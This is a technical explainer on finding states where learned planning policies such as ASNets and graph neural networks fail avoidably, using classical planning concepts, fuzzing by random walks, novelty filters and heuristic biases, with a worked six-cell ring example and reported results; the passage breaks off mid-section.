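# Finding states where a learned policy fails, using concepts from classical planning

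## Planning tasks, learned policies and avoidable failures

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with finding sequences of actions that reach a goal. A policy is a function that picks an action in every state of a planning task, and today it is often a neural network trained on examples. Such a network can choose actions quickly, but it is not guaranteed to reach the goal, and it may fail from an untested state even if it succeeded from every state tested. Action-policy testing is a branch of automated planning that aims to find these failing states automatically.

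The approach goes back to *Debugging a Policy* (2022) by Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues, a group based mostly at Saarland University in Germany. They started from the idea that a failure counts against a policy only if some other policy could have done better from the same state. To make "could have done better" precise, they used classical planning, the simplest setting in the field, in which the model of the task is complete, the current state is fully known, and every action has exactly one outcome.

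### States, actions and plans

A planning task has a finite set of state variables, a set of actions, an initial state and a goal. Each variable has a finite list of possible values, and a state assigns one value to every variable. A fact is a variable paired with one of its values, such as "the robot is in cell 3". An action has a precondition (the facts that must hold for the action to be applicable), an effect (the facts it makes true) and a cost of zero or more. The goal fixes the values of some variables and leaves the rest open, so a task may have many goal states.

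A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state, or another given state, to a goal state. Its cost is the sum of its action costs, and it is optimal if no plan from the same state has a lower cost.

As an example, a robot moves around a ring of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, and its goal is to reach cell 0. The task has one variable, the robot's position. From every cell, the robot can move one step in either direction at cost 1, and a step of +1 from cell 5 leads to cell 0. From cell 3, it can also drop into a pit at cost 1, and no action leads out of the pit. The task therefore has seven states, one for each cell and one for the pit.

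A state is reachable if some sequence of actions leads to it from the initial state. The robot can get from any cell on the ring to any other, and to the pit through cell 3, so the choice of initial cell hardly matters. A state is solvable if some sequence of actions leads from it to the goal, and a dead end if none does. The six cells are solvable and the pit is a dead end. The function h* gives the lowest cost of any plan from a state, and infinity for a dead end. For cells 0 to 5, in order, h* is 0, 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, and for the pit it is infinite.

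With seven states, one can run a policy from each state and compare the results. This is infeasible for realistic tasks because each additional variable multiplies the number of possible states. Forty variables with two values each give about a trillion states.

### Estimating the distance to the goal

Computing h* means solving the task optimally, which is often too slow. Planners therefore use heuristics, functions that estimate the cost of getting from a state to the goal (or to some other given state). Work on policy testing often uses two of them, hmax and hFF, which are based on the same simplification of the task.

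When the robot moves from cell 2 to cell 3, "in cell 3" becomes true and "in cell 2" becomes false. The simplification, known as delete relaxation, ignores the second effect. Facts then stay true once they become true, so the robot counts as being in both cells at once. This is physically impossible, but it makes the task much easier because no action can make another action's precondition false.

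*Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2023) describes the computation as a stack of layers. The first layer holds the facts that are true in the current state. The next holds all actions whose preconditions are among those facts, and it is followed by a layer of facts that contains the old ones plus everything these actions add. The construction continues until a new layer adds no facts. If all actions cost 1, hmax is the number of steps up to the first layer that contains every goal fact, which is the cost of the most expensive goal fact. Hoffmann and Nebel introduced hFF in *The FF Planning System* (2001). To compute it, one picks an action that produces each goal fact, then actions that produce the preconditions of those actions, and so on back to the first layer. The chosen actions form a relaxed plan, and their total cost is the estimate.

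On the ring, both heuristics equal h* because there is only one variable and one goal fact. They differ if the robot starts in cell 0 and must visit both neighbouring cells, 1 and 5. The shortest plan is to step to cell 1, back to cell 0 and then to cell 5, so h* is 3. In the relaxed task, the robot still counts as being in cell 0 after it moves, so it can reach both neighbours in two steps and hFF is 2. Either visit alone takes one step, so hmax is 1.

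A heuristic is optimistic, or admissible, if its estimate never exceeds h* in any state. hmax is admissible because any real plan also works in the relaxed task and costs at least as much as hmax's estimate for the most expensive goal fact. hFF is not admissible in general, although its estimate was low in the example. Finding the cheapest relaxed plan is computationally hard (NP-complete, as *Scale-Adaptive Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation in Classical Planning* (2023) notes), so hFF uses a relaxed plan that may contain more actions than necessary, and its estimate can exceed h*.

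Policy testing also relies on a weaker property. Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues (2024), in *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing*, require a heuristic to be safe, meaning that it is infinite only for true dead ends. Every admissible heuristic is safe, and so is hFF, since a state without even a relaxed plan cannot have a real one. In the pit no action applies, so the layers stop at once without the goal and both heuristics return infinity. A dead end can still get a finite value. For example, a car that needs two trips to reach its goal but has fuel for only one is at a dead end, but in the relaxed task the fuel never runs out, so both heuristics return a finite number. Because an infinite value does prove that a state is a dead end, Eisenhut and colleagues use hmax to discard such states, and they use hFF to estimate distances.

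### Policies that neural networks learn

Planning tasks are grouped into domains. A domain defines the kinds of facts and actions, and each instance adds particular objects, an initial state and a goal. In the Blocksworld domain, for example, a gripper stacks blocks into towers, and an instance might specify twelve named blocks, their starting arrangement and the towers to build. A planner has to search afresh for each instance, whereas a general policy covers the whole domain and only has to evaluate the current state to choose the next action. This is the main reason to learn one.

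Most of the experiments on policy testing use Action Schema Networks, or ASNets, an architecture that Toyer, Trevizan and colleagues introduced in *Action Schema Networks* (2017). An ASNet alternates between layers with one small module per action and layers with one small module per fact. A fact module and an action module are connected if the fact occurs in the precondition or effect of the action. Modules that play the same role share their weights, so "move the robot from the hall to the kitchen" and "move the robot from the kitchen to the office" use the same weights. Weights learned on small instances can therefore be reused on large ones, where the network is bigger but repeats the same weights in more places. *ASNets* (Toyer, Thiébaux and colleagues, 2019) describes training the network to imitate the actions that a conventional planner chooses on a handful of small problems. The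 network outputs a probability for each action, and Steinmetz and colleagues turn this into a fixed choice by always taking the most probable applicable action.

The other tested policies use graph neural networks, which attach a list of numbers to every object in a state and update it in rounds. In each round, the network passes information between objects that occur together in a true fact, such as "block a is on block b". It then adds up the lists and converts the sum into a single number V(s), a learned substitute for the distance to the goal. The policy moves to the neighbouring state with the lowest V. *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks* (2021) trained such a network on exact optimal values. In *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022) trained without those values and dropped the requirement that the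 policy be optimal.

They had a good reason to give up optimality. Finding some plan in Blocksworld is easy (put every block on the table, then build the towers from the bottom up), but finding an optimal plan is intractable. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2023), in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, conclude that Blocksworld and many similar domains have general policies that pick each action in polynomial time, but that none of these policies is optimal. Anyone who tests a Blocksworld policy for optimality should therefore expect to find flaws, however well it was trained.

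The usual measure of how good these networks are is coverage, the number of instances that the policy solves from their initial states. The ASNets that Steinmetz and colleagues tested solved all 50 instances of the Scanalyzer domain and all 35 of Gripper, but 24 of 30 in Blocksworld and only 6 of 51 in a variant called Matching Blocksworld. Success in training is a poor guide to coverage. In *On Picking Good Policies*, Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues (2025) applied the original ASNets stopping rule, which ends training once the network has solved every training task in 20 consecutive epochs and otherwise keeps the last version. On the Spanner tasks from a 2023 planning competition, the resulting policies solved 6 of 84 test instances, on average over four training runs. When the group instead kept the version that solved the most tasks in a separate validation set, the average rose to about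 82.

Coverage tests a policy from only one starting state per instance, so even a perfect score can miss failures. The Scanalyzer policy solved all 50 instances, but when Steinmetz and colleagues collected about 64 further states per instance on average, it reached the goal from only about 19 of them, although every state in that domain is solvable. Their collection favoured states where the policy was likely to do badly, so the proportion doesn't estimate how often it would fail in ordinary use. It does show that a policy can succeed from every initial state tested and still fail from many states a few steps away.

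### Two policies on the ring

A run is the sequence of actions and states that results from following a policy from a given state. It ends when the policy reaches a goal state, when no action is applicable, or when a state repeats. The last rule is sound because these policies are deterministic, so one that returns to an earlier state will repeat the same cycle forever. The cost of a run is the sum of its action costs if it ends in a goal state and infinity otherwise.

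Policy A always moves +1. This is the right move from cell 5, but from cell 1 it sends the robot through cells 2, 3, 4 and 5, taking five moves where one step back would have been enough. Policy B behaves like policy A except in cell 3, where it takes the drop.

| Start | Cheapest cost (h*) | Cost under policy A | Excess under A | Outcome under policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | already at the goal |
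| Cell 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | pit |
| Cell 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | pit |
| Cell 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | pit |
| Cell 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | goal at cost 2 |
| Cell 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | goal at cost 1 |
| Pit | infinite | infinite | none | stuck |

If cell 5 is the initial state, both policies have perfect coverage and follow an optimal plan. Only runs from other states show that one policy wastes a few steps while the other ends in a hole.

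### What counts as a bug

Steinmetz and colleagues define a bug relative to a testing objective, a function V that scores how well a policy does from a state. Write $V^\pi(s)$ for the score of policy π from state s and $V^*(s)$ for the best score that any policy achieves from s. Then s is a bug in π if

$$|V^\pi(s) - V^*(s)| > 0,$$

and the size of the difference is the gap. A policy without bugs is one that does as well as possible from every state.

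The quantitative objective scores a run by its cost, and lower is better. Cells 1 and 2 are quantitative bugs in policy A, with gaps of 4 and 2. Cell 3 is not one, since both ways round cost 3. The qualitative objective scores a run 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of cost. Policy A has no qualitative bugs. Policy B has three, in cells 1, 2 and 3, because a plan can reach the goal from each of them but the policy ends up in the pit.

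The pit itself is not a bug in either policy. Both score badly there, but so does every other policy. (For the quantitative objective, the formula as written would ask for infinity minus infinity. Later papers from the group, including *On Picking Good Policies*, avoid this by calling s a bug if the cost of the run is greater than h*(s), which covers both kinds of bug in one line. Infinity is not greater than infinity, so dead ends drop out.)

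The third objective is failure avoidance. The tester specifies a failure condition, such as entering the pit, and a run scores 1 if it never meets the condition and 0 if it does. A policy may pass this test without ever reaching the goal. Suppose policy C moves +1 in cell 4 and −1 in cell 5, so the robot moves back and forth between the two cells forever. Neither cell is a bug under failure avoidance, because the robot never enters the pit from either one. Both are qualitative bugs, because the robot never reaches the goal even though it is one step from cell 5.

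A policy can be tested on a different objective from the one it was trained on. Steinmetz and colleagues give the example of a driving policy, which will have been trained partly on travel time but must above all avoid accidents. Testing whether it avoids accidents makes sense even if nobody expects it to be optimal in other respects. Similarly, reaching the goal at all matters more than reaching it efficiently. Together with the Blocksworld result, this is a strong reason to take qualitative bugs more seriously than quantitative ones, since a quantitative bug may be a flaw that no fast general policy could avoid everywhere.

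Because the definition applies to states, a state can be a bug even when the action chosen there is fine. Cell 2 is a qualitative bug in policy B, yet moving from cell 2 to cell 3 does no harm, since cell 3 is still solvable. The policy's next action, in cell 3, does the harm. An alternative definition would count only states in which the chosen action belongs to no optimal policy, so that only cell 3 would be a bug.

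Policy C is the reason. Moving from cell 4 to cell 5 is part of one policy that reaches the goal (by going on to cell 0), and moving from cell 5 to cell 4 is part of another (by continuing through 3, 2 and 1). Under the qualitative objective, where length does not matter, neither move is an error by itself, but a policy that makes both moves loops between the two cells and never reaches the goal. Steinmetz and colleagues use a similar two-state loop to show that a policy can be free of such local errors and still fail. Their definition catches these cases but does not identify which decision along the run was at fault, a question they left to later work.

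### Failures that nobody could have avoided

This work differs from most earlier testing of sequential decision-making, called falsification, in requiring that a better alternative exist. In falsification, the tester controls the environment and searches for events that make the system under test fail. For example, *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2018 study by Koren and colleagues in which a solver steered simulated pedestrians at a crosswalk until the car hit one. With enough control over the pedestrians, such a search can produce collisions that no driver could have prevented.

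Under the failure-avoidance objective, falsification checks only that $V^\pi(s) = 0$. The 2022 definition also requires that some other policy $\pi'$ has $V^{\pi'}(s) = 1$. Steinmetz and colleagues grant that the first condition is enough where every failure is avoidable by design. Otherwise, the list of failures includes both defects of the policy and failures that no policy could avoid, and a developer who tries to fix the latter is wasting time.

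Their remark that prior work used only the first half is a little too broad, since a 2020 driving simulation study by Nishiyama and colleagues had already tried to separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones. The study also gives some idea of how much the distinction matters. The group ran a rule-based driving program through two intersection scenes, with 15,000 simulations per scene for each of two sets of simulated traffic. After every collision, they rewound the simulation by two seconds and looked for a way to avoid it. They first tried up to 100 other settings of the program's three parameters. If none worked, they switched to a substitute driver that had learned to keep the risk of collision low.

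With varied traffic, 153 collisions occurred in the scene where an oncoming car turns across the lane. New parameters would have prevented 75 of them and the substitute driver another 63, but neither method found a way to avoid the remaining 15. In the scene with crossing traffic, neither method found a way to avoid 80 of the 235 collisions. With more uniform traffic, the same scene produced only 23 collisions, and neither method found a way to avoid 11 of them. The share of failures that the tester could not attribute to the driving program therefore ranged from about a tenth to nearly a half. In some of these failures, another car had left its course and was heading straight for the car under test.

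These shares are upper limits on what was truly unavoidable. A collision counted as avoidable only if a rerun of the simulation avoided it, but it counted as unavoidable if two particular attempts failed, even though a better substitute driver or a longer rewind might have succeeded. Planning has the same asymmetry, because one better run proves that a state is a bug, while proving that it isn't one requires ruling out every alternative.

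Nishiyama and colleagues also distinguished collisions that the same program could have avoided with different settings from those that only a different kind of driver could have avoided. The planning definition does not make this distinction, because Steinmetz and colleagues compare a policy with the best policy of any kind, including ones that no ASNet or graph network could represent. Ståhlberg and colleagues trace graph networks' failures in some domains to relations between objects that the architecture cannot express, and fix these failures by adding extra facts to the state. A state in such a domain can be a bug, in the sense that a better policy exists, even though more training of the same network will not remove it.

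In the ring example, excluding unavoidable failures doesn't hide any danger. If policy B takes the robot from cell 3 into the pit, cell 3 is a bug, and so are the earlier cells from which the policy ends up there. The bugs are therefore states where failure could still have been avoided. The definition does exclude tasks that are unsolvable from the initial state, which have to be fixed by changing the task or the environment. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025), from outside the Saarbrücken group, also uses a search algorithm to check whether a task has any solution, independently of the agent under test.

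### Generating candidates, then confirming them

To test a policy under this definition, the tester first generates a pool of candidate states, typically by random walks from the initial state, and then tries to confirm each candidate as a bug. The group has kept both this procedure and the definition. In *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026) still search for states on which the policy's plan is sub-optimal, and they still test ASNets.

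The second step, comparing $V^\pi(s)$ with $V^*(s)$, is the hard one. In classical planning, the tester can easily obtain $V^\pi(s)$ by running the policy from s, but finding $V^*(s)$ is a planning problem. If the run fails, the tester must find out whether any plan exists from s. If the run reaches the goal at cost 12, the tester must find out whether there is a plan with cost below 12.

Both questions are hard in general. Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, a result restated in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS$_{1}^{1}$* (2026). *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) gives the same classification for deciding whether a plan exists within a given length. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and nobody knows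 a polynomial-time algorithm for them.

Any procedure that always recognises bugs faces this difficulty too. If a policy never reaches the goal from any non-goal state, then such a state is a qualitative bug in that policy exactly if it is solvable, so the procedure would also decide, for any task, whether a plan exists. These are worst-case results, and planners still solve many large tasks quickly. But Steinmetz and colleagues found that optimal planning, which would settle every quantitative question, was completely infeasible on most of their benchmarks. Relying on it is also somewhat self-defeating, since people have most reason to learn a policy where planning is too slow.

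Steinmetz and colleagues use checks they call test oracles, which can prove that some candidates are bugs without having to decide every case. On the ring, a single step back from cell 1 to the goal proves that policy A's run of cost 5 was too expensive, so h* isn't needed. A candidate that no oracle confirms stays undecided and may still be a bug.

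## Collecting candidate states by random walks

Before an oracle can confirm bugs, the tester needs states from which the policy is likely to do badly. To find them, Steinmetz and colleagues adapted fuzzing from software testing, where it means repeatedly changing a program's input until the program misbehaves. Their input is a state, which they change by applying a few randomly chosen actions of the task. The survey *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) classes their fuzzer as pool-based, meaning that it keeps a growing collection of inputs and derives new inputs from old ones.

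### How the fuzzer works

At the start, the pool contains only the initial state of the task. The fuzzer then repeats four steps until the pool holds N states or a time limit runs out:

1. Pick a state from the pool, with equal probability for each.
2. Pick a walk length between 1 and L, again with equal probability.
3. Walk that many steps from the chosen state. At each step, list the applicable actions, discard those that lead to a provable dead end, choose one of the rest at random and apply it.
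4. Add the state at the end of the walk to the pool. If the optional novelty filter is on, add it only if it passes the filter.

Steinmetz and colleagues set L to 5. The pool can still spread much further than five steps from the initial state, because a walk can start from any state already in the pool. If every walk adds a new state, the average member of a 200-state pool is about five walks away, or roughly fifteen steps, although many of those steps will undo earlier ones.

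Walking with the task's own actions guarantees that every candidate is reachable. Each walk starts from a reachable state, and each step applies an action whose precondition holds, so a sequence of actions leads from the initial state to the candidate. Assigning random values to the variables would be faster, but it could produce unreachable states, such as a Blocksworld state where block a is on block b and block b is on block a. A developer could rightly ignore a failure from such a state.

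The dead-end check uses hmax. On the ring of six cells, a walk in cell 3 can move to cell 2, move to cell 4, or drop into the pit. hmax is infinite for the pit, so the fuzzer discards the drop and chooses between the two moves. Without the check, the pit could enter the pool, where it would be a useless candidate and any later walk that started from it would be stuck. Because hmax is safe, the check never makes the tester miss a bug, but dead ends with a finite value, such as the car without fuel for its second trip, still enter the pool as ordinary candidates.

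### The novelty filter

Random walks tend to return to similar states, so the novelty filter keeps the pool varied. It is based on a measure that Lipovetzky and Geffner developed for planning search. The novelty of a state is the size of the smallest set of facts that hold together in this state but in no state of the pool. With a threshold of 1, a state enters the pool only if it contains a fact that no pool state contains. With a threshold of 2, a new pair of facts is also enough, even if each fact already appears in the pool.

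The threshold strongly affects how large the pool can grow. A task with forty two-valued variables has 80 facts, and the initial state already contains 40 of them. At a threshold of 1, each further state must contribute at least one of the other 40, so the pool can never grow beyond 41 states. The same task has 3,120 pairs of facts, 780 of them in the initial state, which leaves plenty of room for a pool of 200. It has nearly 80,000 triples. Steinmetz and colleagues found that a threshold of 1 was too strict in many domains and that anything above 2 took too much computation, so they used 2. The ring has only one variable, so the filter admits each cell once and the pool stops growing at six states. Because the pool can stop growing before it reaches its target size, the fuzzer also needs a time limit.

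### Steering the walk towards long runs

The walk as described so far does not depend on the policy. Ideally, each walk would end in a state with a larger gap than its start state. Steinmetz and colleagues call such an end state a fuzzing bug relative to the start state. The fuzzer can't compute the gap without knowing the best possible score, so the policy-quality bias uses only the policy's own runs.

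With the bias on, the fuzzer looks one step ahead before it moves. For each action a that survives the dead-end check, it runs the policy from the state that a leads to. If the run reaches the goal, the weight w(a) is the number of actions in the run. If the run fails, w(a) is 0. The fuzzer then chooses action a with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{w(a)}{\sum_b w(b)},$$

where the sum covers all actions under consideration.

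For policy A, which always moves +1, a walk from cell 5 goes first to cell 4, because the policy needs two moves from there and none from the other neighbour, cell 0, which is the goal. The walk then moves to cell 3 with probability 3/4, and from there to cell 2 with probability 2/3. A three-step walk from cell 5 therefore ends in cell 2, one of policy A's two quantitative bugs, with probability 1/2. If the fuzzer chose its steps uniformly, the probability would be 1/4.

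A long run is weak evidence of a bug, though. Policy A needs three moves from cell 3, but so does every other policy. The bias leads walks away from the goal whether or not the policy performs badly in the states they reach. Later biases are meant to correct this by comparing the run's length with heuristic estimates of the distance to the goal.

Although failing states have zero weight, the fuzzer still collects them. When it looks ahead and finds a state from which the policy fails, it immediately submits that state to the pool, subject to the novelty filter, and continues the walk elsewhere. Steinmetz and colleagues give two reasons for steering the walk away from failing states. Bugs often form connected regions, and many bugs from one region are less interesting than bugs from different places. Dead ends also form regions, because every state that follows a dead end is also a dead end,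 so a walk that entered one would collect nothing else.

Policy B fails from cells 1, 2 and 3, each time because it drops into the pit from cell 3. When a biased walk is in cell 4, the fuzzer puts cell 3 into the pool and the walk turns back to cell 5. The zero weight slows exploration of the region but doesn't stop it, because a later walk can start from cell 3, which is now in the pool, and discover cell 2.

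Switching on the bias makes longer runs more likely and also adds failing neighbours directly to the pool. The example command in *Code and Benchmarks of the ICAPS'22 Paper "Debugging a Policy"* (2022) appears to have a separate option for the second change, but the published experiment only compares having both changes with having neither.

### What the walks found

Steinmetz and colleagues tested ASNet policies in ten domains. They used Toyer and colleagues' trained policies for Blocksworld and Matching Blocksworld, and trained policies for the other eight themselves. They kept only the 237 of 415 instances that the policy solves from the initial state, because they considered testing mainly of interest for policies of some quality. For each instance, the fuzzer had five hours to collect up to 200 states.

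The group could count qualitative bugs exactly. In seven of the domains every state is solvable, so every failure is a bug, and for the other three they wrote special programs that decide whether a state is solvable. They had no such method for quantitative bugs, so they counted only those that at least one of their oracles confirmed, and the true shares may be higher. The table gives both shares in per cent, with quantitative bugs as a share of the states from which the policy reaches the goal. The novelty filter was on throughout.

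| Domain | Instances | Qualitative, bias off | Qualitative, bias on | Quantitative, bias off | Quantitative, bias on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 24 | 8.5 | 64.4 | 33.8 | 56.5 |
| Matching Blocksworld | 6 | 5.9 | 1.1 | 53.5 | 60.0 |
| Floortile | 14 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 37.9 | 49.0 |
| Gripper | 35 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Satellite | 16 | 16.9 | 85.7 | 38.3 | 74.9 |
| Scanalyzer | 50 | 4.0 | 28.5 | 13.8 | 16.3 |
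| Spanner | 40 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Storage | 7 | 21.0 | 44.5 | 17.1 | 23.4 |
| Transport | 24 | 17.7 | 50.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| VisitAll | 21 | 79.9 | 86.9 | 28.8 | 23.1 |

(The shares seem to be averages over instances, with each instance counting equally however small its pool. This would explain why Scanalyzer has only 28.5% qualitative bugs although the policy failed from about 70% of all the states collected there.)

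The bias made qualitative bugs much more frequent in Blocksworld, Satellite, Scanalyzer, Storage and Transport. It made them rarer in Matching Blocksworld, probably because nearly the whole pool consisted of dead ends that hmax had failed to recognise. With the bias on, the average Matching Blocksworld pool held 139 states. The policy reached the goal from 8 of them, and only about 1% of the other 131 were solvable. The Floortile pools were similar, averaging 186 states, of which the policy solved between one and two, and under 5% of the rest were solvable.

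Spanner shows how so many dead ends can pass the check. A worker walks along a one-way path, picks up spanners that each work only once, and has to tighten the nuts at the end. If the worker walks past too many spanners, the task becomes unsolvable because the worker can't go back for them. In the relaxed task, however, a used spanner stays usable, so one is enough for all the nuts and hmax is finite. The average Spanner pool had 143 states. The policy solved three of them, and the rest were unsolvable.

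In these domains, the rule for failing neighbours hinders the search for bugs. A failed run looks the same whether or not a better policy could have succeeded, so the fuzzer adds unrecognised dead ends to the pool as readily as bugs. A stronger dead-end detector would help but would require more computation per step. The drop in Matching Blocksworld comes from only six instances, so its exact size means little.

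The novelty filter had little effect on the share of candidates that were bugs. The share that were qualitative bugs was 64.3% without the filter and 64.4% with it in Blocksworld, and fell from 56.2% to 50.9% in Transport. The filter did make the bugs more varied. In Transport, the proportion of qualitative bugs containing a pair of facts that no other bug contained rose from 37.0% to 58.4%, which is expected because the filter selects for new pairs. The number of separate bug regions is more informative. It rose from 1.1 to 5.7 per instance in Transport and from 1.1 to 7.1 in Storage. This count may slightly overstate the filter's effect, because two regions that look separate could be connected through bugs that the fuzzer never collected.

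### The cost of running the policy at every step

The bias is slow to compute because the fuzzer has to run the policy from every neighbouring state before each step. An ASNet typically took at least 0.2 seconds to choose one action on these benchmarks, so five hours are enough for at most 90,000 choices. If a run takes 100 actions (many took more) and each state has ten neighbours, the fuzzer can take about 90 steps, or some 30 walks.

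To weigh the benefit of biasing the walks against the extra computation time, Steinmetz and colleagues ran the fuzzer for up to 48 hours on two Blocksworld and two Scanalyzer instances, testing each candidate as soon as it entered the pool. The unbiased walks produced the first bugs sooner. The biased walks usually overtook them given enough time, but meaningful results took hours. The researchers expect the extra computation time to fall for policies that are faster to evaluate than ASNets.

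In *Action Policy Testing with Heuristic-Based Bias Functions* (2023), Schuler, Eisenhut and colleagues limited the computation by cutting off each run after 50 actions and allowing at most 200 policy actions per step of the walk. Even so, the biased fuzzer collected an average of only 42 states per Blocksworld instance in one hour, while the unbiased one reached the maximum of 100. In VisitAll, the averages were 29 and 96.

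They also compared the two fuzzers on equal numbers of candidates, measuring the share that were confirmed bugs of either kind. The bias raised this share from 35.6% to 64.2% in Storage and from 75.0% to 92.3% in Satellite. In Matching Blocksworld the share fell again, from 8.3% to 2.0%. In Blocksworld, where the bias had been so effective in 2022, it made almost no difference (19.7% without it and 19.4% with it).

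Several changes could account for this. The newer fuzzer no longer adds a failing neighbour directly to the pool. It gives the neighbour an infinite weight instead of zero, so the walk moves into it, and only the state at the end of the walk becomes a candidate. The fuzzer also cuts runs off at 50 actions, so it misses failures that take longer to appear. Finally, Schuler and colleagues counted only failures for which their oracle could find a better plan, whereas the 2022 experiment counted every failure in Blocksworld. The large gain in 2022 may have come mostly from collecting failing neighbours and little from weighting by run length, but nobody has published a comparison that would settle this.

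In their 2024 study of fuzzing biases, Eisenhut and colleagues repeated the comparison with more domains and a second type of network. For ASNets, the bias raised the share of confirmed bugs in eight of twelve domains, for example from 42.4% to 68.2% in Scanalyzer. For graph neural networks, it made a clear difference in only one of six domains, VisitAll, where the share rose from 41.3% to 59.4%. The evidence that long runs indicate bugs therefore comes mainly from ASNets.

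The bias can also distort a comparison of oracles. In the 2022 experiment, the average biased pool in VisitAll contained only about three states from which the policy reached the goal, so an oracle for quantitative bugs had almost no states to test. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) returned to uniform walks because of such side effects.

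### States the task can reach and states the policy can reach

In classical planning, a fixed policy follows exactly one run from the initial state. In the experiments above, this run always reaches the goal, because the testers excluded every instance where it doesn't. If the policy starts from a later state on the same run, it simply completes the rest of the run and reaches the goal too. None of the qualitative bugs in the table can therefore lie on the path that the policy takes from the initial state. Actions of the task lead to each of them, but the policy, left to itself, would never choose those actions. (Quantitative bugs can lie on the path. From cell 1, policy A passes through cell 2, and both are bugs.)

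These bugs matter in practice only if the policy may encounter such a state in one of two other ways. First, a general policy is supposed to work on every instance of its domain, and another instance may start in the state where this one fails. Second, something the model leaves out, such as a slipping wheel or a person moving a block, may put the robot in that state.

The 85.7% share in Satellite doesn't measure how likely either event is. Turning off the bias wouldn't help, since real tasks don't begin at the end of a random walk, whether uniform or biased. To estimate how often a policy fails in use, a tester would need to know how often each starting state and each disturbance occurs, and sample accordingly. The shares are suited to comparing fuzzers on the same policy, but they don't carry over even to another network trained for the same domain. In Gripper, Schuler and colleagues confirmed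 about 95% of the candidates as bugs, while Eisenhut and colleagues, who used their own implementation of ASNets a year later, found no bugs.

One could instead collect candidates along the policy's own runs. In their 2023 work on metamorphic oracles, Eisenhut and colleagues chose not to report every bug they found on such runs, because states from one run are closely correlated and would fill the list with variations of the same failure. In the classical setting, this method also yields very few candidates, since the policy has only one run from each initial state.

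This changes when actions can have several outcomes, because the same policy then has many possible runs. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov et al., 2025) starts every test in an initial state, lets the policy choose all the actions and varies only the outcomes. The policy can therefore reach every failure found this way by itself, although it may take an unlikely series of outcomes.

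## Steering the search with heuristic distance estimates

The policy-quality bias favours long runs, even when they are long only because the goal is far away. A heuristic such as hFF can help by estimating how long a run needs to be to reach the goal.

### Preferring states far from the goal

The simplest heuristic bias doesn't take the policy into account. Schuler and colleagues tried such a bias in 2023, scoring each neighbouring state by its estimated distance to the goal so that walks tend to move away from the goal. The idea is that a policy has more chances to go wrong on a long route than on a short one. The bias is also quick to compute, because hFF takes far less time than running an ASNet. In each of seven domains, the fuzzer collected an average of at least 90 of the 100 requested states within an hour.

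The distance bias is flawed because it ignores what the policy does. On the ring, cell 3 is farthest from the goal, but policy A, which always moves +1, is optimal there. If a walk is in cell 2 and the bias uses the exact distance h*, cell 1 gets weight 1 and cell 3 gets weight 3, so the walk moves to cell 1, policy A's worst bug, with probability 1/4. A uniform walk would move there with probability 1/2.

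The experiment matched this expectation. In Storage, the share of candidates that the oracle confirmed as bugs rose from 35.6% with uniform walks to 41.1% with the plain heuristic bias. It fell from 75.0% to 61.9% in Satellite and from 8.3% to 4.4% in Matching Blocksworld. In the other four domains, the shares for the two methods differed by less than two percentage points. A useful bias has to combine both kinds of information and favour states from which the policy takes a long route although a short one exists.

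### Three measures of a run's shape

Eisenhut and colleagues proposed three such biases in 2024. Let $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_n$ be the states on the policy's run from $s$, with $s_0 = s$, and let $c(s_i, s_j)$ be the cost of the actions that the policy takes between $s_i$ and $s_j$. If the run is incomplete, $s_n$ is the last state that the fuzzer computed. The heuristic $h(s, t)$ estimates the cost of getting from state $s$ to state $t$, and $h(s)$ estimates the cost from $s$ to the goal. Each bias computes a value for every pair of states on the run, with $s_i$ before $s_j$, and keeps the worst one.

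The loopiness bias measures how close the run comes to returning to an earlier state:

$$B^{\text{loop}}_h(s) = \max_{0 \le i < j \le n} \big( c(s_i, s_j) - h(s_j, s_i) \big)$$

In a task without dead ends, a deterministic policy can fail only by looping, so a run that almost closes a loop is a warning sign. The formula gives a high value when the policy took many steps from $s_i$ to $s_j$ but could get back in a few. It includes the number of steps taken because consecutive states are often one step apart in both directions, so a short way back between them doesn't suggest a loop.

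The detour bias compares the same stretch of the run with the estimated cost of going directly from $s_i$ to $s_j$:

$$B^{\text{detour}}_h(s) = \max_{0 \le i < j \le n} \big( c(s_i, s_j) - h(s_i, s_j) \big)$$

The surface bias uses only distances to the goal. It subtracts the progress made between the two states from the cost of making it:

$$B^{\text{surf}}_h(s) = \max_{0 \le i < j \le n} \big( c(s_i, s_j) - (h(s_i) - h(s_j)) \big)$$

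If $h(s)$ is infinite, $s$ is a dead end and the surface bias is minus infinity. The name comes from studies of planning heuristics, such as *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011), that treat a heuristic's values as a landscape over the states of a task. If the distances are exact, the values fall by the cost of each action along an optimal run. Suppose a driver starts a trip with an estimated 60 minutes to go and, after driving for 30 minutes, still has an estimated 50 to go. The estimated total has risen from 60 to 80 minutes, so the surface value is 20.

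Eisenhut and colleagues (2024) renamed the measure that Schuler and colleagues (2023) had called "loopiness" to "detour". The two versions are the same except that the 2023 one replaced negative values with zero. The 2024 paper then used "loopiness" for a new measure, that of the way back. The text below uses the 2024 names, including for the 2023 results.

With exact distances, policy A's run from cell 1 scores as follows, depending on how many steps the fuzzer computes before it stops:

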